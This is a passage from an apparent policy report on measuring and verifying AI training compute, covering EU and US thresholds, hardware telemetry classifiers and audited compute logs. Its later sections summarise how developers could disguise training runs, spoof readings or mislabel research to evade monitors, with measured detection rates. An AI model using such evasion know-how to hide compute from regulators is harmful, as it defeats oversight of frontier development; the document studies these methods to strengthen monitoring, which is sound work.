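| Power draw | Power meters | Power does not rise in proportion to speed, so each chip model needs calibration |

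Providers also have to be careful about which measure of utilisation they use. In common monitoring tools, "utilisation" usually means the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. A chip can be busy 98% of the time and still perform only 40% of the operations it could at peak speed. A provider that multiplied peak speed by 98% would estimate that the customer with 20,000 H100s had used about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly two and a half times the real total.

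Performance counters avoid this confusion, but the provider may be unable to read them on bare metal and have to rely on power and network data instead. Combining several readings reduces the error because their weaknesses differ. Heim and colleagues point out that even a perfect count is only an upper limit for any one workload, since the provider cannot know that every operation contributed to that workload.

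### Whether counters are worth the cost

A provider can reuse its billing data at almost no cost, and for most customers the data is enough to tell whether they have crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that threshold in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 28 million H100-hours at full speed, or 70 million at 40% utilisation. A customer who has used fewer than 28 million cannot have crossed it, and one who has used well over 70 million very probably has. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, the uncertain cases are customers who spent between about $140 million and $350 million. There can't be many of those, and a provider would need better measurements only for them.

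Storing the measurements is cheap. Ten readings per second from each of 20,000 chips, at eight bytes a reading, would fill about eight terabytes in 60 days, while renting the chips for that long would cost $144 million at the same price. The contractual requirements are a larger burden. Heim and colleagues say providers would have to describe the collection in their terms of service, with clear rules on storage and use, but expect this to differ little from how companies already treat sensitive customer data.

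That expectation is reasonable for power and network readings, which providers already collect. It is less so for counters on bare metal, where the provider would have to install monitoring software on servers that the customer expects to control alone. Detailed counter readings could also reveal to a competitor how efficiently a developer trains, which is a valuable trade secret. A cheaper first step would be to ask the customer to declare its utilisation and compare the answer with power draw.

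Counters improve accuracy only if the machines' operator is honest. The operator can alter both the counter readings and the bill, so a regulator needs separate proof to trust the total.

### Why a provider must track the rate as well

A customer can use a very large cluster and leave before its total compute use attracts attention. Running 50,000 H100s for 20 days at 40% utilisation performs 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even full utilisation would give only 8.5 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilisation, the customer would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, and hardly anyone uses compute at that rate except to train a very large model. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both operations per second and total operations, since a developer might run successive parts of one training run with different providers.

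Several proposals for international agreements also set limits on computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. The total compute above which training would be forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of the four also set a speed at which licensing or monitoring would begin: 16 H100s, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (roughly 100 H100s) and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (roughly 1,000 H100s). Even the highest of these speed thresholds would cover clusters far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

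The US export rule of November 2026 also uses capacity, with a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for data centres that serve restricted companies. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips concerned, so the threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s.

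At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and almost 13 months to reach the EU's 10²⁵. A restricted company that rented 1,000 H100s to serve a finished model would exceed the export threshold on its first day but never come near the total in Executive Order 14110. The choice of threshold depends on the aim. BIS wants to deny certain companies a useful amount of computing power for any AI purpose, while a threshold on total training compute is meant to identify a few exceptionally large models.

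A high capacity threshold can also miss customers whom a threshold on total compute would catch. Executive Order 14110's reports on foreign customers covered only runs on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. A foreign customer who used 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation would have exceeded the total compute threshold by a wide margin without reaching the capacity threshold.

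### Number formats

The ceiling of 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 20,000 H100s holds only for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so for a customer training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling would be 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the total at 40% utilisation would be 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider cannot tell from the bill which format the customer used, and one run may mix several. A cautious provider could assume the fastest format that the chip supports, but this would produce more false alarms.

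The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach a FLOP threshold in about half the chip-hours. Total processing performance (TPP) avoids this problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, and doubling the speed while halving the bit length leaves the product almost unchanged. The export authority can therefore calculate a cluster's capacity without knowing which number format its users will choose.

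### The EU's method

The AI Act makes the developer of a model responsible for estimating its training compute. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, provided the developer documents its assumptions. One method is the hardware formula that cloud providers would use. Another starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

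Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations needed for each parameter and token, with about two to produce a prediction and about four to adjust the weights based on the error. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost exactly what 20,000 H100s produce in 60 days at 40% utilisation, so a regulator could check a developer's figure against a cloud provider's. The provider cannot make this comparison alone because it does not know the size of the model or the amount of data.

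The Commission recommends the formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so multiplying by the full number would overstate their total compute. For very long training texts, the formula would understate the total because it leaves out operations that grow with the length of the text. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

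With a 30% margin, a developer could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was slightly over the 10²⁵ threshold. If a cloud provider assumes 40% utilisation, the margin covers any true value between 28% and 52%. A rough estimate from the bill may therefore be good enough for EU purposes if the provider knows the number format and all the usage belongs to one training run.

### Which operations count

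A customer's compute rarely all goes to one training run, and the law does not count all of it. The table summarises how the Commission treats the main activities when it assesses whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Counts towards the model's total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples later discarded | Yes |
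| Training other models whose weights go into the final one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results are thrown away | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | No |
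| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

If all this work takes place on one provider's machines, the provider's total will be higher than the legal one. Egan and Heim estimate that development takes two to four times the compute of the final run, which gives an idea of the difference. The provider's total can also be lower than the legal one, because a developer may generate training data through another company's model or fine-tune on its own hardware, and neither appears on the cloud provider's bill.

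To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when they need them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the operations in training. Performance counters would include this recalculation, but the Commission says developers may leave it out. A developer's simple estimate from parameters and tokens could therefore be closer to the legal figure than an exact count from the chips.

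Hardware failures cause a similar discrepancy. When a machine breaks down, the cluster returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The hardware formula includes these repeated steps because they are part of the cluster's running time, but a developer counting each training token once would leave them out. The Commission excludes failed research but does not mention repeated steps.

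*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward a model's training compute, but the AI Act's explanatory text includes it. When one company modifies another's model, the EU guidelines generally make the modifying company responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A cloud provider that hosts only the modification may know exactly how much compute the modification used but still be unable to apply this test, because it does not know how much the original model used.

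### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The rule on discarded samples can greatly increase the compute a developer must count. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but must count generating all 100. If the model being trained also generates the samples, and they are equally long, the two-to-six ratio above gives about 200 operations of generation for every 60 of training. A developer who counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

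Reinforcement learning has the same structure, since the model produces many attempts and learns from their scores. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests they should include the compute used to produce these attempts. Generating text usually leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused than pre-training does, so a provider that applied the same 40% to both would overstate the number of operations used to generate text.

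*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows how a developer can apply the EU formula to such work. It calculates each training stage separately, and for every reinforcement-learning stage it adds 32 Nvidia B200 accelerators that ran another model to judge the answers. The Commission excludes training such a judge model, but its list of exclusions does not mention running one. For the large model, *Thomson* uses utilisation rates measured while training the small one. Even a developer with full access to its own machines may therefore have to estimate part of the total, and a cloud provider would have to estimate more because it cannot see where one stage ends and the next begins.

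### What a correct total leaves open

Even if a provider knows exactly how much compute a customer used, it may not know what the customer used it for. A customer that performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months may have trained one model above the American threshold, a dozen models at around the EU's, or a small model that it then served to millions of people. Heim and colleagues similarly note that a set of accelerators could run one large job, several small ones or a finished model with the same amount of compute.

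The network layout can rule out some of these possibilities. To rule out more, the provider has to recognise the kind of work under way or ask the customer. The total is still useful as an upper limit, because no model trained entirely on that account can be above the threshold if the total is below it.

Inference can account for a large share of a customer's compute, but *Beyond Training* found that existing legal compute thresholds count training and attach no duty to inference. Heim and colleagues consider inference compute worth measuring because it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A provider that could separate inference from training would have a rough measure of how widely a customer was using a model, even without knowing which model.

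### Compute and capability

Governments chose training compute because they can quantify it before anyone has tested the model. The Commission also uses it to decide which models are "general-purpose", with 10²³ FLOP as one of its indicators. Slaughter and May report that the Commission concedes training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example could supply in 18 days. The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement brings the compute needed for dangerous capabilities below a threshold it once exceeded.

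Growth in computing power causes the opposite problem: more models exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. Lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms would capture even more of them, while raising it to follow the largest models would miss models trained more efficiently. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

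Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A small model trained on a large model's outputs can gain much of the large model's capability, and EU guidance does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. Developers can also improve results after training by using more compute on each answer, which does not add to the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are still useful for finding potentially capable models at the training stage, but do not govern what happens afterwards.

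That limited role seems right for compute accounting too. Pre-training a frontier model from scratch still takes an unusual amount of hardware, so a large total is a good reason to ask questions, though a small one is poor evidence that a model is harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest using other indicators alongside compute, such as the type of training data, the model's architecture and its ability to act with little supervision. A provider can't learn any of these from billing or power data, so a regulator would have to get them from the developer.

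## Recognising large training runs from hardware readings

Workload classification uses hardware readings to find out what a customer did with its compute, without looking at the customer's code or data. It depends on training and inference putting different loads on the hardware, which they normally do. The best evidence so far comes from an experiment with at most eight accelerators at a time, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

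### The steps of a classification

In the process that Heim and colleagues outline, before any customer arrives, the provider lists the types and sizes of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The researchers expect a short list, because providers tend to specialise in a few hardware configurations. The provider also avoids most of the work by ignoring customers whose clusters are too small. For example, a customer with 200 accelerators cannot train a frontier model in a useful time.

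The provider then runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration, records the readings and labels them by type of workload. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings. A provider can use the recordings to set simple rules by hand or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It would have to repeat this process from time to time, since new chips and new training methods change the readings.

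When a customer asks for one of the listed clusters, the provider:

1. checks the customer's identity;
2. asks the customer to declare what it will use the cluster for;
3. samples telemetry while the workload runs, for example once a second;
4. reduces each stretch of readings to features, which are summary numbers such as the average power draw, how much it varied and how regularly it repeated;
5. runs the classifier on the features to get a category and a level of confidence;
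6. investigates if the category contradicts the declaration or the confidence is low.

Most companies that train a frontier model will probably say so in their declaration, so the provider needs the classifier mainly to catch customers who declare inference but train a model instead. Requiring a declaration also lets a regulator punish customers for lying about their workload, which it couldn't do if nobody had asked them.

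The provider has to investigate without seeing the customer's code. It can ask the customer for an explanation, check whether the network layout suits the declared work and examine a longer period of readings. If the explanation is plausible but impossible to check, the provider must decide whether to report a mere suspicion.

### How training differs from inference

The table, based largely on Heim and colleagues, compares typical pre-training with a typical inference service. The last column lists legitimate uses of a cluster that would make inference look more like training.

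| Reading | Pre-training | Inference | Honest use that blurs the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network | Often separate groups, each running a copy of the model | A very popular service |
| Accelerator activity | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand | Working through a long queue of documents |
| Traffic between nodes | Heavy and regular, in patterns that depend on how the developer divides the work | Light if each copy fits in one node | Serving a model too large for one node |
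| Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | Steady requests and answers | Generating synthetic data for later use |

On a shorter timescale, training repeats the same step many times, which *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides into three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the hardware calculates how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the power draw dips briefly. Inference has only forward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and found that the update was the most recognisable sign of training.

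A provider that takes only one reading a second cannot reliably identify a cycle shorter than two seconds, and it may miss a brief dip between readings. It has to rely on slower patterns, such as how steady the load is over half a minute.

Average readings alone cannot reliably distinguish training from other work, so a classifier also has to use how readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the intensity was in the range typical of training. For example, a language model processing a prompt can have almost exactly the same intensity as one being trained.

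Changes to the weights in memory would be the most direct evidence of training, because training alters the weights and inference does not. Heim and colleagues list these changes among the possible readings but say providers cannot currently observe them.

### The MIT Supercloud result

Early research on classification aimed to help data centres run more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster with Nvidia V100 GPUs. The recordings included seven readings per GPU, among them power, temperature and memory use. The challenge was to use about a minute of readings to identify which of 26 variants of ten neural-network models a job was running. The best of their traditional machine-learning methods was correct 93% of the time. Most methods did worse on the first minute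 of a job than on the middle, perhaps because different models load and prepare their data similarly.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% by using each job's whole recording. They divided it into equal windows and gave the classifier either the average of each window or the variation within it.

Heim and colleagues cited this result in 2024 as a sign that classification was possible, but doubted that it would carry over to commercial clusters. Researchers had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had covered few hardware configurations and sizes. Heim and colleagues' warning about a 5% error rate also referred to results like this one.

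A more basic problem is that all the labelled jobs were training runs, so the experiments never tested whether the readings can distinguish training from inference. The test may also have been too easy. Weiss and colleagues treated each GPU's recording as a separate example, which gave them 19,481 examples from the 3,430 jobs. They then split the examples into training and test sets, apparently without keeping those from the same job together. If so, the classifier could have labelled a test recording correctly because it had trained on another GPU's recording of the same job.

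### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether hardware readings can be used to make the distinction regulators need. They used NVML, Nvidia's standard monitoring interface, to take nine readings every second: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent each way between the GPU and the rest of the server.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

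They divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. Unlike Weiss and colleagues, they kept all the windows from a run together when splitting the data, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had learned from.

| Measure | Result | What it means |
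|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the right label |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier labelled as training |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it labelled as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of its "training" labels that were right |

Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, so a provider would not have to wait long for a first result. A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card often had an error rate above 50% on data-centre chips. A provider that has examples from several kinds of hardware might therefore not need a full new set for every chip it buys.

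The experiment is much less informative about the clusters that matter most. No run used more than eight GPUs, all in one node, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. A frontier run exchanges data among thousands of nodes. Rahman and Tajdari expect this communication to make training easy to recognise, which is plausible but untested. They also did not test a service that answers many users at once, which is the workload a provider would most often need to distinguish from training. They used only Nvidia chips, so the accuracy on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips is unknown.

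The results also depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume a tenant who controls its own programs but not the server's operating system, as on a virtual machine. A large AI customer on bare metal could alter the readings before the provider receives them. An operator hiding work from a regulator could do this on every machine. The regulator would need signed readings, sensors outside the operator's control, or tests that still work when neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores such tests.

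### Customers who disguise their work

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and monitor for five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how often these succeeded, and retrained the classifier with the new examples. The classifier detected all 20 of the resulting families of disguise in full once it had examples of them, but a real provider may not have examples of what a customer is about to try. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of the training data.

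| Kind of disguise | Detection by a classifier trained only on ordinary work | Detection by a classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard or how steadily the GPU works | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other kinds of work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
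| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designing the disguise with knowledge of the classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

The average across the unseen families was 92.2%, or 95.2% excluding attacks by someone who knew the classifier. This was much better than the classifier without any examples of disguise, which missed some kinds almost completely. But a high average gives a regulator little assurance if an evader can choose the disguise that works best, and one family from the first round still escaped detection 41% of the time.

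Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rate on several GPUs partly to patterns of data exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in a node. None of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, though, so the classifier can only have used the traffic's indirect effects, such as those on power draw or GPU activity. A provider that measured the traffic directly might do better.

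The lowest rate, 43%, was for low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mixed with a lot of inference. When the evader knew the classifier but trained the whole model, the average rate was 87%. LoRA leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so its updates are short and hard to notice. Developers use it to adapt a finished model, so the 43% result matters less for finding a frontier pre-training run than for finding a customer who modifies a downloaded model.

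Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with inside knowledge of the classifier a "disaster scenario", comparable to someone stealing it from the regulator. Evaders may have such knowledge more often than this description suggests. Rahman and Tajdari have published their own classifier and invited others to attack it, which is a good way to find weaknesses, but a regulator that did the same would give every evader inside knowledge. If the regulator kept its classifier secret, an accused customer would find it hard to challenge the result.

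Disguising a training run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four methods on a single GPU and found that they reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a run that would normally take 90 days would take 125 to 293 days. To finish on time, the developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, and the extra chips would appear on the bill.

Some disguises leave evidence outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a power meter and found that the components other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Under four families of disguise, those components drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguise kept the main processor busy. A provider that meters each server's power could notice this increase even if the GPU's own readings looked normal.

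### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to disguise everything else. Since the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens. They argue that an evader can use this energy at a different time, but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training.

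A provider measures power but does not know how many tokens the customer has processed. By the same three-to-one ratio, training on one million tokens takes as much energy as inference on three million. If both take an hour, their average power draw is the same. A customer could therefore train on one million tokens and declare three million tokens of inference, and the declaration would be consistent with the meter reading. To use the ratio as evidence, the provider would need a separate token count, which normally only the customer has.

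The ratio is also less stable than it looks, because it compares numbers of operations and the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on an Nvidia A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing only the values altered it by a factor of 1.9. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation. A customer's choice of data and number format can therefore hide much or all of a threefold difference.

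The classifier does not have to rely on this argument. Rahman and Tajdari's version for practical use first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. For the second step, they removed absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed from the features and kept only patterns over time, so an evader cannot succeed merely by matching the usual power level of inference. Energy still adds to the cost of evasion, because a customer who hides training among real inference has to pay for both.

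### Reinforcement learning

Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation takes two operations for every six of training, or a quarter of the total.

Generation takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the computation, because utilisation is usually lower during generation than during training. If utilisation were 10% during generation and 40% during training, for example, generation would take 57% of the chips' time. If the developer also kept only one attempt in ten for training, that share would rise to 93%.

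A reinforcement learning run can consist mostly of inference, so a classifier that judged each 30-second window separately could be right about every window and still label most of the run as inference. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their training runs, so they have no detection rate for it. The nearest case they tested was a disguise that mixed training with larger amounts of inference. A classifier trained on ordinary work detected 52% to 60% of this, and one trained on other disguises detected 87%. Reinforcement learning might be easier or harder to recognise, depending on how the developer schedules training and inference.

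The developer can also generate attempts and update the weights on separate machines. The generating machines then run inference all day, and the updating machines may be too few to pass the provider's size filter. The generating machines still need regular copies of the new weights, which are sent over the network. A provider that hosted both groups could look for these transfers. If the developer split the groups between providers, each provider would have only part of the evidence.

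A provider that mistook generation for ordinary inference would also underestimate a model's training compute, because the compute used to generate attempts probably counts towards it under the EU guidelines. If the developer kept one attempt in ten, the provider would leave out 77% of the total.

There is still no good reason to think Heim and colleagues' favourable verdict on classification applies to reinforcement learning. For now, a provider would learn more by asking the customer whether it uses the outputs to train a model, and could then check the answer against the network traffic.

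### False alarms

A small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms if reportable runs are rare. Suppose that providers check 1,000 clusters, of which ten have a reportable training run and the other 990 do no training. If the classifier made one decision per cluster with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would flag, on average, 9.9 of the ten runs and 30.3 of the other clusters. Only about one alarm in four would be correct. Precision was 97.4% in the experiment because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training.

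In practice, many of the 990 clusters would be training smaller models that nobody has to report. The classifier recognises training of any size, so it would flag these as well. If 300 of the clusters were training small models, the total would rise from about 40 alarms to about 330.

The size filter solves much of this problem. If only 40 of the 1,000 clusters are large enough for a reportable run, and all ten runs are on those 40, the other 30 would cause about one false alarm. Declarations reduce the number of investigations further. If nine of the ten developers declare their runs, the provider only has to investigate the undeclared run and perhaps one innocent customer. That is manageable, although the undeclared run is also the most likely to be disguised.

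These examples assume a single decision for each cluster, but the experiment measured errors for 30-second windows. A day has 2,880 such windows, so an error rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 false alarms a day for an innocent customer. A provider would have to combine the windows, for example by investigating only when most of a week's windows looked like training. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were random, but they are more likely to be concentrated in certain workloads. An unusual inference service that resembles training for half a minute may resemble it all week, and the provider would keep suspecting the same customer until it learned to recognise that service.

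The provider can also adjust how confident the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a higher threshold and regulators a lower one, so a law requiring classification would have to specify who sets the threshold.

### The cost of looking more closely

Taking the nine NVML readings does not measurably slow the customer's work, according to Rahman and Tajdari. The provider's larger expenses would be the labelled examples, which it has to keep up to date, and staff to investigate alarms.

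More detailed monitoring can slow jobs drastically. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a debugging tool to read performance counters for individual pieces of GPU code. Rahman and Tajdari report that this adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. That is too slow for any developer to train a frontier model.

The method published in sept-usc's *Wave* code checks whether a model in use is at least as large as, or no larger than, the company running it claims. It was not designed to monitor a whole training run. In the code, the test data for a minimum size come from requests that generate only two tokens. A provider that checked one typical request in 10,000 would increase the total running time by only 0.1% to 0.5%. Detailed profiling could therefore be practical as an occasional spot check, provided the company could not predict which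 request the provider would choose.

Cloud companies already look for cryptocurrency mining, which criminals often run on other people's accounts. Gangwal and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers could use hardware performance counters to detect covert mining. They predicted that miners could avoid detection by limiting their activity, but would earn less. Disguising a training run involves much the same trade-off.

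Mining is easier to police than hidden training, however. The owner of a hijacked account wants the provider to find the miner, whereas a company hiding a training run owns the account it uses. Running at half speed to avoid detection may make mining unprofitable, but a developer may accept the delay to get a frontier model. A provider that wrongly suspects mining can resolve the mistake directly with the customer, while wrongly reporting a training run involves the government.

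## Proving a compute total to an outsider

A company might tell a regulator that it used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, a little under a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Crossing the threshold would bring new duties, so the company has a reason to understate the total. The regulator has only the reported figure, and the company controls the chips, the bills and the scheduler's logs.

The regulator needs evidence that a company used no more than a certain amount of compute, which is hard to produce. A company can show that it carried out one training run, but this doesn't rule out a second run on machines the regulator doesn't know about. Lifland therefore has auditors check both that the known compute was used as the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute.

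Auditors could start examining company logs with existing technology. Chips that sign statements about their own software are already on sale, though for a different purpose. Cryptographic proof of training works only on a small scale.

### What goes into an audited log

Dean and Larsen want each AI company to keep a database that accounts for every GPU-hour it uses. Every entry gives the type of GPU and the time window, and the other details depend on the kind of work.

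| Kind of work | User | Details of the work | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account | Model, tokens, usually the transcript | Whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Internal account | Model, tokens, usually the transcript | Research jobs it launched; whether the data feeds into training |
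| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the monitor | Model, tokens, usually the transcript | The workload it watches |

The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds them up. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which work counts as capabilities research, a category that includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in service count as idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to customers and 7% is idle. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

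These percentages don't give the training compute of any one model. To calculate it, an auditor would start at the final training job, follow the links back to the jobs that generated its data, and add up the work that the law counts. The log records hours, so the auditor would still need to know the utilisation to convert them into compute. The code and datasets help because they supply the parameter and token counts for the EU formula.

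What counts towards a compute total can change how a company behaves. If safety tests counted towards a cap, for example, a company near the cap might run fewer of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for standards that are hard to game and don't discourage companies from managing risks.

A complete log must also account for every GPU-hour as either work or idle time. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, that is 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the company declared 7% of them idle, that would be equivalent to 7,000 idle chips. If those chips were H100s secretly working at 40% utilisation, they would perform 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. An auditor could compare the declared idle time with power readings, since idle chips draw much less electricity.

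### Weak points in the log

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a binding limit would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They mark seven attacks on their diagram, five of them at the point where workloads become log entries, as expected given that the company writes the log itself.

The other two attacks are to use another company's compute and to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry about these in particular because neither requires an outright lie. A researcher who needs more GPUs has a reason to describe a project as safety work, and managers under the same pressure have little reason to object.

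The log also has gaps that the company can't easily fill. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. An auditor would see how many tokens such a customer used but couldn't read them, so the company could hide its own research in such an account.

To discourage false labels, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company has not labeled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were falsely labeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one falsely labeled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Because the company would write the descriptions, an auditor would need to examine the projects themselves.

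Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first under SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, or about $1 million every half hour. Dean and Larsen therefore want the disclosures to move into financial reports, or a regulation with serious penalties, as soon as possible. They expect this to lead to more internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure the figures were true.

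Financial reports would also give the auditor a total to compare with the log, but they are less useful for checking how the company divided its compute. Anthropic's filing shows that it spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

### How much a 6% error could hide

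Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. How much that error matters depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. They consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error were 6% of the declared amount, a company that declared 15% could be using 15.9%. If it were six percentage points of all the company's compute, the company could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

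An error of this size matters more when enforcing a threshold for single training runs. Six per cent of Anthropic's half-year spending is $537 million. At $5 per H100-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, this would buy 107 million hours, enough for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A log could be accurate to within 6% and still leave out a run above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At a lower price per hour, the missing run could be larger.

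The figure is also reliable only if the auditor knows about all the machines. An auditor who checks a random sample of log entries can estimate how many are wrong, but the sample can't include a data centre that is missing from the log. To find one, the auditor would need other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, electricity bills and contracts with cloud companies.

The 6% figure is an estimate based on argument, and it would take a trial audit to show whether anyone can achieve it. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because the issue is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal. For now, the figure is more useful as a target for auditors than as a margin set in law.

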